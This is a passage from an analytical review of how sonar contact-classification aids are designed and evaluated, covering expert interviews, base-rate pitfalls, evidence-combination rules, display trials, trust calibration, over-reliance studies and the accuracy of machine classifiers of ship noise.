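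The counts also show a change that the teams themselves might miss. Teams made about one sonar classification per contact in both scenarios, but speed estimates fell from about 1.3 per contact in the quiet scenario to 0.9 in the busy one, and periscope classifications fell from 3.0 to 1.7 in total. In the busy scenario, teams therefore had more sonar classifications and fewer chances to check them by eye. The scenarios themselves caused part of this difference, because the busy one began with a near collision that forced the submarine to dive.

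Most of these results come from trained beginners, and the researchers analysed messages and tasks, not whether the classifications were correct. The submariners' results were within the range of the other teams', but one team is too few to show that experts work the same way as beginners.

The sonar controller's position fits what happened in both submarine accidents. On the *Greeneville*, news of the stronger signal may have stopped at the sonar supervisor. In the Irish Sea, the chief petty officer took the report of a strange noise to the control room, where the command team dismissed it. These are only two accidents, and most sonar reports pass through this person anyway. But a researcher who can interview only a few people should probably include whoever holds that job.

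### Which incidents people remember

Klein and MacGregor warned that interview studies are biased towards memorable incidents. In the Irish Sea, the crew misidentified most of the fishing vessels around them, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The submarine must also have passed within 4,000 yards of several others, closer than the Navy's rules allowed. This became known only because of the collision. An interviewer would have heard about one difficult contact, even though the team had been making the same mistake repeatedly.

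Choosing incidents by their outcome can also make a cue look much better than it is. Suppose a crew meets 1,000 contacts, 50 of them trawlers. A certain rhythm is audible in 90% of the trawlers and 20% of the other vessels.

| | Rhythm | No rhythm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trawlers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vessels | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Operators who think back to the trawlers will correctly remember that nearly all of them had the rhythm. But at sea, the operator hears the rhythm first and has to decide what it means. Only 45 of the 235 contacts with the rhythm (19%) are trawlers, and the other 190 are easy to forget because nothing happened. The share is the same as for the invented operator B's submarine reports. The cue is still useful because it raises the chance of a trawler from 5% to 19%.

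The same rhythm would mean something different among the 40 fishing vessels and seven merchant ships near the *Karen*. If the fishing vessels were all trawlers, about 36 of them would have the rhythm, along with one or two merchant ships, so 96% of the contacts with it would be trawlers. An operator could describe the cue in identical words in both places, so the designer has to get the traffic figures from another source.

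A design team could find this out without examining all 1,000 contacts. If radio broadcasts identify the vessels, the team could study all 50 trawlers and a random sample of 50 from the other 950 vessels. About 10 vessels in the sample would have the rhythm, and since each represents 19 vessels, the team would estimate that 190 of the 950 have it. Interviewers could also ask about some of these ordinary contacts, preferably at the end of the watch, before the operators forget them.

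### Why rare events may still deserve the attention

Researchers who prefer unusual incidents can reply that help matters most in rare events. An operator who handles the 950 other vessels well needs no aid for them, but missing one trawler can kill its crew. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to study trawlers, because a random 40 of the 1,000 contacts would include two on average, and about one such sample in eight would include none. Interviews about memorable incidents are a much quicker way to find out what makes the rare cases hard.

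That is a good reason to begin with those incidents, but an aid designed for trawlers would run on every watch and respond to other vessels too. Using the rhythm alone, it would raise 190 false alerts while catching 45 trawlers, or about four false alerts per trawler. If each alert asked the operator to listen for another minute, the false alerts would take about three hours over 1,000 contacts, which may be acceptable. If each alert sent the submarine up to periscope depth, the crew would probably stop using the aid, much as Canadian crews left their sonar's automatic detection unused.

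## Trials of decision aids built from expert knowledge

Even an aid that reproduces an operator's knowledge exactly may not help a crew, because the knowledge could be wrong or people could trust the aid too much. To find out whether an aid helps, researchers have to compare how people do the job with and without it. Performance improved with the aid in several such trials, but it is much less clear that the interviews with experts were the reason.

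### Programs that encode what experts know

HASP/SIAP, which Penny Nii and colleagues described in 1982, was an early attempt to turn sonar analysts' knowledge into software. Some of its rules grouped lines into sets of harmonics, and others linked those sets to machinery and then to vessels. In tests, the program interpreted the data about as well as experienced analysts. This suggests the rules captured something useful, but comparing the program with analysts cannot show whether analysts would do better with its help.

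*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes Horizon, a prototype from the 1990s meant to help a submarine's sonar supervisor combine uncertain evidence. Most of its knowledge came from reference books such as *Jane's Fighting Ships*. It links the Oberon class of submarine, for instance, to Australia and Canada, a speed of 17 knots and two diesel engines. An expert helped build these links, but they describe ships and contain little about how operators reach a decision.

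In Horizon, each source of evidence divides 100% of belief among the possible answers and can leave some of it uncommitted. One way to combine two sources is Dempster's rule:

Combined belief in A = (sum of products for pairs that agree on A) / (1 − K)

K is the sum of the products for pairs that contradict each other. The rule discards those pairs and scales up the rest, which can produce absurd results when sources disagree. Suppose one source gives 99% to "merchant ship" and 1% to "submarine", while another gives 99% to "trawler" and 1% to "submarine". "Submarine" is the only option that both sources consider possible, so the rule gives it a probability of 100%.

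Horizon reduces this problem by discounting each source first. It uses the Australian Navy's terms for confidence in a source, with a discount of 0% for "certain", 20% for "probable" and 40% for "possible". It also offers a rule by Philippe Smets that assigns the conflicting belief to "unknown" instead of discarding it. The table shows the results for the invented contact.

| Method | Merchant | Trawler | Submarine | Uncommitted | Unknown |
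|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Not used |
| Dempster's rule, 20% discount | 44% | 44% | 1% | 11% | Not used |
| Smets's rule, 20% discount | 16% | 16% | 0.3% | 4% | 64% |

The last row is probably the most useful to a sonar supervisor. Mansell notes that a high "unknown" value can mean the evidence conflicts, the vessel is missing from the database, or the vessel is disguising its sound. But the result depends heavily on the 20%, and a programmer cannot work out that number from a navy's use of the word "probable". Mansell was still investigating whether the values were appropriate.

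The supervisor also has to notice when two pieces of evidence have the same origin. If two independent sources each give 60% to "trawler" and leave the rest uncommitted, Dempster's rule combines them to give 84%. If both pieces of evidence are harmonics of one engine, the figure should stay near 60%. Mansell reports praise for Horizon's interface, but this doesn't show whether supervisors classified contacts better with it.

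Copying experts' cues into software can cause errors even when the experts are right. *A Study of Scaling Issues in Bayesian Belief Networks for Ship Classification* (2013) describes a prototype that classified images of ships by the features human interpreters use. The developers initially assumed that the software would recognise each feature as reliably as a person, but it often behaved differently, which introduced additional errors. The prototype still worked "surprisingly well", although the developers had not been able to analyse its performance in detail.

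The same could happen with sonar. Suppose an operator hears a winch on 80% of trawlers and wrongly thinks they hear one on 2% of other vessels. When this operator reports a winch, the odds of a trawler rise by a factor of 40. If software reports a winch on 50% of trawlers and 10% of other vessels, its report should raise the odds only fivefold. If a designer gave the software the operator's figures, the odds it calculated after reporting a winch would be eight times too high.

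### Displays redesigned after interviews

The most direct test of the CDM as a design tool involved AWACS, a US Air Force radar aircraft. Its weapons directors guide fighters towards hostile aircraft and send the fighters to tankers for fuel. Klein (1993) reports in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that he and others interviewed weapons directors in 1991 and redesigned their display. The researchers did not know the job beforehand and had no particular reason to think the display was bad. They learned from the interviews that directors struggled to find a tanker quickly when an aircraft was low on fuel, and to judge the relative speeds of friendly and hostile aircraft.

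In the trial, 17 weapons directors used the current display in one session and the revised one in another. They had between 266 and 4,300 hours of experience with the current display and 4.5 hours of training on the revised one. An experienced director rated their performance without knowing which display they had used.

| Measure | Result with the revised display |
|---|---|
| Overall rating (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 2.82, compared with 3.77 |
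| Hostile strikes completed | 20% fewer |
| Average depth of hostile penetration | 30% less |
| Friendly aircraft lost | 15% fewer |
| Refuelling in the air | 76% more |
| Aircraft returning to base for fuel | 18% fewer |

The difference in ratings was statistically significant, and it is more impressive because the directors were so used to the old display. Some other results are weaker. Twelve of the 17 directors allowed at least one hostile strike with the old display, compared with nine with the new one. Even if three directors improved and none got worse, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Practice could also explain part of the improvement if most directors used the new display second.

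The large increase in refuelling is consistent with the interviews having correctly identified the tanker problem. However, the team also corrected memory and attention problems, which a display design specialist might have noticed without a CDM interview. Klein is clear that interviews can establish what a display should show but not how to show it. In the AEGIS work, interviews revealed that officers needed to see changes in an aircraft's altitude, but the designers had to invent a way to display them.

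The display that Morrison and colleagues built for AEGIS commanders also drew on CDM interviews, expert advice and tests of teams using existing equipment. Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions. Each team had the new display alongside its usual displays for two of the missions, and the researchers varied the order. Observers checked once a minute and found the two officers attending to the new display 66% of the time.

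With the new display, the teams did less talking to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant. A designer would also want to know how often the teams warned or attacked harmless aircraft before calling the display safer, since a more active crew could make more of those mistakes.

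One part of the display was not useful, although it was based on an accurate description of how experts think. The interviews had suggested that officers mostly assess aircraft by matching features to known patterns, so the designers included coloured squares showing how well an aircraft matched a template for known threats. The officers disliked the squares and did not use them as intended, and the designers removed them from the next version. Officers may match features so easily that they need no help, or the squares may have been a poor way to help.

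The researchers lacked the resources to test the other parts separately. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a follow-up planned in 1999 that would have made it even harder to identify the cause of an improvement. TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) was the Navy programme behind the display. Eight six-person teams would use ordinary equipment, and another eight would have the new display and about five and a half hours of additional training. If the second group did better, either the display or the training could be responsible. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to help refine the procedure.

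In 2000, James Staszewski and Alan Davison designed landmine detection training from recordings of an expert searching for mines. Soldiers who were taught the expert's techniques then found many more of the mines that contain little metal. Recording avoids the errors of memory that affect interviews, and because the researchers knew where the mines were, they could tell which techniques were associated with success. They produced a training course rather than a decision aid, but sonar researchers could similarly record operators who score well on known vessels.

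### An explanation in experts' terms

The explanations in VINAS use contrasts from a repertory grid. Klein considered the grid one of the less useful methods for designers, because a set of contrasts does not explain how someone makes a decision. That objection matters less for VINAS, because its explanations depend more on words that operators understand than on a theory of how they think.

McCabe reports that VINAS increased performance and trust in two experiments. The aim was "appropriate trust calibration", meaning that people trust the classifier when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Higher average trust, even with better performance, does not show that trust was calibrated in this way.

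An invented example shows why. People use a classifier with no explanation, with a persuasive explanation that makes almost every answer sound convincing, or with an informative explanation that helps them spot errors. When they reject a wrong answer, they find the right one half the time, but when they reject a right answer, the answer they choose instead is always wrong.

| Explanation | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Correct out of 100 in familiar water | Correct out of 100 in unfamiliar water |
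|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75% | 40% | 66 | 48 |
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 77 | 41 |
| Informative | 90% | 20% | 80 | 60 |

The classifier correctly identifies 80 of 100 contacts in familiar water and 40 of 100 in unfamiliar water. In a trial in familiar water, both explanations would increase trust and performance. In unfamiliar water, the persuasive explanation would make people less accurate than no explanation.

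A navy considering VINAS should therefore look at how often participants accepted the classifier's right and wrong answers, and whether those rates changed when the classifier became less accurate. It should also check whether the participants were sonar operators. Novices might gain more from an explanation than operators because they know less, or gain less because terms like "wandering beat" mean little to them. Operators can also use their own knowledge to contradict a classifier, which could make a persuasive explanation less dangerous.

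Ingram, Moreton and colleagues argue in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* that people can adopt autonomous systems successfully only if their trust matches how well the systems perform. Sonar operators may struggle to judge this at sea because they often never learn when a classifier was wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

An expert system contains solutions to the problems its designers anticipated, so it may be least useful when people most need help. In 1987, Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system was designed so that technicians mainly gathered data and carried out instructions. But the technicians encountered faults the system did not cover, vague instructions, and mistakes they had to recover from. To handle these, they needed to understand the equipment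 and take an active part in solving the problem.

The same could happen with a sonar aid that has an operator measure the shaft rate, count the blades and then accept a label. If the vessel has a damaged propeller, the operator has to recognise that counting the blades no longer makes sense. An operator who has spent years only entering measurements may be less able to recognise this.

People can also follow bad advice when they have enough information to reject it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had attended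 university and done the same task in 2022. The table covers only advice attributed to the AI in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Received correct advice but did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
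| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate over-reliance because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted figures are about twice as high. The adjustment accounts for differences such as age, background in AI and accuracy in practice rounds, and the cadets still did better.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this difference. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task, since they were right in 77% of practice trials, compared with 52% for the public. Each trial had two possible answers, so the public did little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice accuracy counts against this explanation, though five practice trials are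 only a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues describe the 44% and 45% as "algorithm aversion", meaning that people reject a machine's good advice. These figures are probably much too high. The 516 trials are close to the total number of easy trials in which cadets should have received AI advice, so they seem to include trials where the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. If about half the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials. Cadets as accurate as they were in practice would have started with the wrong answer in about 59 of those, and they switched in 29. On this rough estimate, they ignored the advice about half the time when it could have helped, which would still waste much of an aid's value.

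The researchers' description of the advice also influenced the cadets. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the source had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to test results is generally sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. If a navy tells crews that an aid is "extensively tested", they may accept more of its answers in waters where nobody has tested it.

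Over-reliance could be worse in sonar because the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while an operator may have only a faint and ambiguous sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, improving a classifier would reduce its mistakes but make operators less likely to catch each one that remained. The experiment did not test whether people miss something because an aid gives no alert, which is a serious possibility for an operator who watches dozens of contacts.

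Researchers can look for these problems by designing trials that are likely to make an aid fail. Klein describes an emergency system whose screens showed which organisations had received a call and which had replied, but did not list those that had not replied. An ordinary test would probably not have revealed this omission, so the evaluators recommended a scenario in which an important organisation never called back. A sonar trial could include a fishing vessel that makes no trawl noise, a merchant ship slowing to collect a pilot, and a submarine missing from the database. CDM interviews would be a good source of such cases even if they contributed nothing to the aid.

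### An interface based on the constraints of the work

Designers can also start from the work itself instead of experts' accounts of their decisions. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms* (Fay, 2023) used cognitive work analysis, which describes what a system is for, what its users must balance, and what its equipment and surroundings allow. It then used ecological interface design, which aims to make those limits visible so that people don't have to work them out in their heads. For example, a map can directly show how a bearing limits where a contact can be.

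The resulting interface, GIST, combines sonar and target motion analysis on one map. It calculates some possible positions automatically and warns the operator when a proposed solution does not fit the latest bearing. Fay still had regular access to specialists during the design, and researchers interviewed and observed five serving submariners at a Royal Navy trainer to check the underlying analysis. They asked the submariners to sketch their screens from memory, then watched people use the real ones, partly to catch what the interviews had left out.

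Fay aimed to recruit 60 people, mostly students and other novices, and had each person use both GIST and a conventional interface in an easy and a difficult scenario. GIST produced statistically significant improvements in performance, and people found it more usable and less demanding. Fay scored how well people assigned trackers to sounds, merged trackers that followed the same vessel, and estimated where vessels were. None of these scores measured whether people classified vessels correctly, so the trial provides little evidence about classification. Unlike the AWACS directors, the novices had not spent years learning the conventional screens, so it may have been easier for GIST to outperform the conventional interface.

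Fay also compared GIST with another new interface, the "Mashup", which came from user-centred design. People found the Mashup more usable and less demanding, and did better at assigning trackers with it, but they estimated vessels' positions more accurately with GIST. Fay inferred that each interface did best on what its design process had emphasised, and suggested combining the two approaches.

This comparison is more informative than most because both interfaces were new. It suggests that the choice of design method can affect which tasks improve, and a navy worried about collisions might accept a less pleasant interface in return for better positions. But the comparison included only one interface of each kind, and a different team using the same methods might have obtained the opposite result.

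### Why the interviews rarely get a fair test

Most of these trials compare a new aid with an old display. If people do better with the new aid, the improvement could come from the interviews or from anything else that changed.

| Trial | Compared with | Other differences that could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Revised AWACS display | Current display | Better layout, and fixes for general memory and attention problems |
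| AEGIS display | Existing displays alone | More screen space, and graphs in place of numbers |
| AEGIS follow-up | Existing displays alone | About five and a half hours of training |
| GIST | Conventional interface | Two jobs merged, automatic calculations and warnings |
| GIST | Mashup | Almost every aspect of the design |

Suppose operators classify 60% of recordings correctly with an old display and 75% with a new one based on interviews. If the same designers could have reached 72% using only manuals, good graphics and a day of watching operators, the interviews added only three of the 15 percentage points gained. Researchers cannot work out the interviews' contribution from an ordinary trial because nobody builds a new display without interviews for comparison.

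A navy that only wants a better display would have good reason to adopt the new one based on the AWACS results, and may not care what caused the improvement. But a design team needs to know the cause to decide whether to spend months on interviews, and because it could waste effort copying the wrong part of a successful project. If most of the AWACS improvement came from making tankers easier to find, for example, a short list of operators' complaints might have been enough.

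A fair test would give several design teams the same data, equipment and budget. Half the teams would also receive the results of CDM interviews, while the others would spend the same amount of time observing operators or studying the task in some other way. Operators would then use all the finished displays on contacts with ground truth. Each group would need several teams because, as Klein's altitude example shows, much depends on the designers' own ideas, and a single talented team could produce the better display whatever information it received.

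That would be expensive, but researchers could test VINAS much more cheaply by changing only the words in the explanation and keeping the classifier, layout and training the same. One version would use the sonar experts' contrasts, another those of the sound engineers who took part in the repertory grid study, and a third plain acoustic measurements. If operators rejected more of the classifier's wrong answers with the experts' words, the improvement would be due to the elicited knowledge. If all three versions worked equally well, designers could probably take the words from a textbook and use the experts' time for something else.

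## Choosing which classification tasks to support

Designers have to choose a task before they have an aid to test. Interviews can inform the choice, because a decision requirements table lists decisions that experts find hard, but they may not show where a machine would help most. A machine may be no better than an operator at a hard task, and some of the most useful work for it may be too routine for anyone to mention.

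### Why the hardest task may be the wrong one

A merchant ship that slows down to collect a pilot can sound like a fishing vessel. If the sounds themselves overlap, a classifier that receives only the sound will confuse them too. Its label would rest on the same evidence as the operator's judgement, but the operator might mistake it for independent support. A useful aid would need different information, such as a record of where trawlers usually work.

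In other cases the display or the team causes the difficulty. The operator in the invented interview struggled with a changing propeller rate partly because they had to remember it for half an hour. A graph of the rate would remove the need to remember it, without classifying anything. On the *Greeneville*, the technician's screen showed the other ship within 4,000 yards but he did not report it, so a more accurate estimate alone would probably not have prevented the collision.

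Designers should also consider how often a task comes up. Suppose operators correctly classify 20 of 40 difficult contacts and 950 of 1,000 routine ones. An aid that raised accuracy by five percentage points on the difficult contacts would correct two errors, while one that raised it by two points on the routine contacts would correct 20. The aid for difficult contacts would be the better choice if mistakes about them were more than ten times as serious. But a designer who relies on CDM interviews may never make this comparison, because the interviewer asks only about unusual incidents.

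The aid may also change the job. If software classifies the merchant ships, operators will spend more of the watch on ambiguous contacts and get less practice with ordinary ones, which they need for comparison. The command might also use the time saved to give each operator more contacts. Interviews about past work can't show how hard the remaining work will be.

### Designing for work that does not exist yet

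David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, called this the "envisioned world" problem. Designers have to predict how people will use a system that nobody has used, and the only experts available are experts in the old job. The new job may need skills that no one has yet, such as knowing which sounds a particular classifier tends to get wrong.

One response is to ask experts to imagine the system. For *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes*, Hart, Steane and colleagues (2023) interviewed five British mountain rescue volunteers about a made-up search for a missing person, with and without a drone. They then asked what the volunteers would do with a confidence estimate from software that identified objects in the drone's pictures. The volunteers indicated that they would look for other evidence before acting on a detection.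 For instance, they might check whether an elderly person could have walked that far from where they were last seen. Hart and colleagues recommended showing details such as size, speed and distance travelled beside each automatic detection.

The recommendation is sensible because it draws on how the volunteers already judge sightings, but their prediction about their own caution is weaker evidence. In the West Point experiment, some cadets abandoned a correct answer because of an AI's bad advice, and probably few of them would have predicted this. Hart and colleagues also noted that drone teams change their methods quickly, and they called for tests against real practice.

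A mock-up would provide better evidence at modest cost. Researchers could put an unfinished display in a simulator and supply its labels by hand, deliberately including some wrong ones. Operators would then react to an aid instead of imagining one, although this still would not show how they would work after a year with it.

In *You can't just add autonomy*, the naval engineer Gladman argues that submarine designers cannot leave these questions until late, and that autonomy affects the control room and the division of authority as well as the software. The article is an opinion piece without data, but its point about timing is practical, since a navy can replace a classifier much more easily than it can rebuild a control room.

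### An interview that starts with the future system

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, combine questions about past incidents with questions about an imagined system. They wrote the guide for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. They recommend interviewing at least three to five experts in each role, for about 90 minutes each:

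1. The interviewer describes the planned system in enough detail for the expert to imagine using it.
2. The expert lists three to five main tasks and says which need the most thought.
3. They discuss the current automation, including any difference between its intended and actual use.
4. The expert briefly describes a challenging incident.
5. For the last hour, the interviewer asks how the expert and the new system should work together.

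The last part adapts ACTA's knowledge audit. The interviewer asks when the current equipment gives unreliable information, what the system should report while it works, and what the expert would *not* want a "digital team member" to do. A sonar operator might gladly let software keep the log but object to it entering labels in the tactical picture.

Analysts then sort the answers into ten themes, such as whether people can redirect the machine and whether they know when to trust it. Each theme comes with general requirements, which the analysts make specific. For an automated telescope, the requirement that operators can redirect the machine's tasks became a requirement that they can intervene if the machine starts to close the dome. The sonar equivalent might be that operators can reopen a contact the software has filed as routine.

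Interviewers spend only a few minutes on the incident, without a timeline, and McDermott and colleagues let those who are short of time skip both it and the discussion of current automation. For sonar, those are probably the parts to keep, because they deal most with what people have actually done, such as leaving an automatic detector unused. The order of the questions is also a problem, because an operator who has just heard about an automatic classifier will probably think of incidents in which one would have helped. Interviewers could avoid this by asking about the incident first.

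The procedure starts with an already proposed system, so it is better for shaping an aid than for deciding whether to build it. McDermott and colleagues include a later check on a working prototype. When they tried this in 2017 on software for directing unmanned vehicles, they found that the software started some plans without explaining why, and that a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. Experts who had only imagined the software might well have missed both faults.

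### Criteria for dividing the work

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to use interview results to choose between three modes. In "automation", the AI completes the task. In "augmentation", which corresponds to decision support, the AI informs or recommends and a person decides. In "collaboration", the person and the AI exchange information over several rounds, each building on the last.

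*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 criteria drawn from earlier research. These include whether the task involves a decision, how much it varies, how serious a mistake would be, and whether workers need to keep the skill. An answer scores 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours collaboration. Four of the criteria count double or triple. The researchers applied the scheme to nine scientific tasks, using cognitive task analyses with 24 experts.

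| Workflow | Task | Score | Suggested mode |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Growing protein crystals | Choose the first test conditions | 30 | Augmentation |
| | Decide whether crystals have formed | 24 | Augmentation |
| | Choose follow-up conditions | 35 | Collaboration |
| Annotating genomes | Find the genes | 35 | Collaboration |
| | Work out what they do | 35 | Collaboration |
| | Check the results | 30 | Augmentation |
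| Digitising specimens | Photograph the specimen | 16 | Automation |
| | Transcribe its label | 25 | Augmentation |
| | Check the records | 29 | Augmentation |

The suggestions look reasonable, but the researchers grouped the scores into modes after seeing them, so the nine tasks do not test the boundaries between modes. The scoring also involves a good deal of judgement. The two researchers who scored each task gave opposite answers about 20% of the time and differed by a smaller amount on another 15%.

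Adding up points can hide a serious risk. The researchers marked photographing specimens as a high-stakes task, yet it was the only task whose score favored automation, because it was simple and routine. Irons and colleagues accept that some factors may need to override the total. In sonar, the danger of hitting a trawler should be one of them, however repetitive the task is.

Irons and colleagues also point out that the scheme describes the task as it is today, and that interviews focused on demanding decisions may miss easier work that suits automation. The criteria also do not cover whether an AI can do the task at all. For example, high uncertainty counts in favour of collaboration, but if a contact is so faint that neither the operator nor the software can get more evidence, further exchanges between them will not help.

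### What sonar classifiers can do

Published accuracy figures for ship classifiers vary widely, largely because researchers divide their recordings differently. If the same ship appears in both the training and the test recordings, a model can score well by recognising that ship instead of its type. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one public collection, the same model was right 89% of the time when ships appeared in both sets and 42% when they did not.

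The higher figure probably exaggerates accuracy even for a crew that meets the same ferries every week, because the usual method also puts neighbouring seconds of one recording into both sets.

Hashemi and colleagues kept the ships separate in their own, larger collection and reached 66.5% with five categories (cargo, passenger, tanker, tug and background noise). Cao and colleagues got a similar result with four ship types. They also trained a model to identify 50 individual vessels, and its top five choices included the right one about 70% of the time. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) set a harder test, in which a system had to match a ship to a recording of an earlier passage without having trained on that ship.

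| Test | Best first-choice accuracy | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Five categories, new vessels | 66.5% | Hashemi and colleagues |
| Four ship types, new vessels | 69.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| Naming one of 50 vessels from training | 53% | Cao and colleagues |
| Matching one of 40 new vessels to an earlier passage | 35% | Tyagi |

The 35% comes from combining two methods that scored 25% and 26% separately. Tyagi, who has applied for a patent on part of the system, concludes that such results can help an analyst work through a shortlist but do not amount to identification.

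These scores aren't directly comparable with the 39% to 57% that Mackie's operators achieved, because the vessels, categories and recordings differ. The model also had some advantages that a submarine crew lacks. The ships in Hashemi and colleagues' tests were within 2 kilometres of the hydrophone, and the recordings were selected automatically to include only one ship that close. But the model classified five seconds of sound at a time, while an operator can listen for minutes. Combining many clips should help, though perhaps not much, because the researchers found that errors depended far more on the individual vessel than on its distance. A model that gets one clip of an unusual tug wrong may get most of the others wrong too.

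### Unfamiliar sounds and scarce recordings

Around 2021, the US Navy submariner Pfau warned in *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* that crews would struggle to trust classifiers that cannot report a vessel as unfamiliar. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026) have since made progress on this problem in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, with a system that compares four pictures of the same sound, including DEMON. If a contact resembles a cargo ship in one picture but not in another, the system is more likely to reject it as unknown.

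They scored it with a measure that is high only when a system both classifies known ships and rejects unknown sounds:

H = 2AR / (A + R)

H is the harmonic mean of A, the share of known clips that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and R, the share of unknown clips that it rejects. With A at 70% and R at 10%, H is only 17.5%. The new system's average H was 57.2%, compared with 28.0% for the best system that did not adjust to new conditions. That is a large improvement, but a system with A and R both at 57% would still mishandle about 43% of known clips and accept about 43% of unknown ones. Some of the changes in sea conditions were simulated.

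Several existing methods tested in the same experiments adjust to the most recent batch of clips, on the assumption that it contains a mixture of ships. But at sea, a batch of 16 five-second clips often comes from one passing vessel, so the methods adjust to that vessel. Their accuracy on known types fell from about 72% with shuffled clips to 42% in natural order, well below the 69% of a model that made no adjustment. A conventional test would miss this problem, so a navy should test classifiers on continuous recordings.

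Moving a classifier to a new site causes further problems. At the sites studied in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026), ships came near some hydrophones more than 200 times as often as they came near others. The share of correct alerts would differ between such sites even if the classifier worked equally well at both. The paper warns that scores from randomly chosen stretches of a collection of recordings do not predict performance at a new station.

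Accuracy improves slowly as recordings are added. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of vessels raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one. If that trend continued, a gain of 10 points would take 16 times as many vessels. Cao and colleagues added recordings from other hydrophones and gained less than a point, well within the variation between runs. Pfau notes that there may be only a few minutes of sound from a foreign navy's newest ship.

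Results from imaging sonar are more encouraging. In *Mine-JEPA* (2026), a classifier for mine-like objects on the seabed matched or beat one based on a large general vision model, after preliminary training on only 1,170 unlabelled sonar images. It classified small image patches, and the researchers had not yet tested it on searching whole images. The approach might also work for ship noise, but seabed images differ enough from the sound of a faint propeller that it would need testing.

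### Classifiers in naval use

In July 2026, crews of two US Navy helicopters used a classifier called SensorMAX during the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii. According to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026), the helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating hydrophones), and the software monitored the sound they picked up and helped the crews identify targets. When a new target appeared, operators labelled its sound, retrained the model in under five minutes and sent the update to the helicopters.

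Lockheed Martin's announcement contains no figures for accuracy or false alarms. A company engineer told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that the system had cut 7.5 minutes from the initial detection of a training target, compared with the five or so the team had expected. The engineer considers it ready for real operations, while Navy officials are not discussing their immediate plans. A system can detect targets sooner partly by reporting on weaker evidence, so a buyer would also need the false alarm rate.

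A crew with SensorMAX can also manage eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. Interviews about the old equipment could not have covered this kind of change. An operator with eight feeds may have less time to check each label than an operator with four, even if the labels are better.

Rapid retraining makes the operator's own label more important. In an exercise, someone knows what the target is and can correct a mistake, but in a real hunt a wrong label could enter the model and reach the whole force within minutes. The next time the software gave that label, the operator might take it as confirmation, even though the software had learned it from the original guess.

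Independent public evidence is scarce. The US Navy has asked companies for AI decision aids for its submarine combat system, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Begins Search for Machine Learning Combat Assistants on Submarines*. But navies struggle to test even conventional sonar software at sea. In 2022, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the Navy had partly completed a laboratory test of two versions of its standard submarine sonar and had tested neither at sea, because the fleet had not provided vessels in time.

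### Tracing failures between operator and aid

A designer can look for some problems before building anything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) models the person and the machine as separate loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. The analyst draws both loops, marks every point where information passes between them, and applies a general list of failures to each point. The analyst then makes those failures specific to the job and traces their causes and effects through the diagram.

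For the person, the list covers using the output as intended, misusing it, abusing it and ignoring it. For the machine, it has six questions:

- **Accuracy:** how often is the output acceptable?
- **Bias:** do the errors follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input always produce the same output?
- **Stability:** can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- **Uncertainty:** does the machine take account of doubtful inputs and report its own doubt?
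- **Robustness:** does performance decline gradually near the limits of what the designers planned for?

One example is a hypothetical air traffic control aid that recommends a landing order. If the order keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore it or may accept it without understanding it. Because the same fault can lead to either reaction, measuring only how often controllers accept the advice would not reveal the cause.

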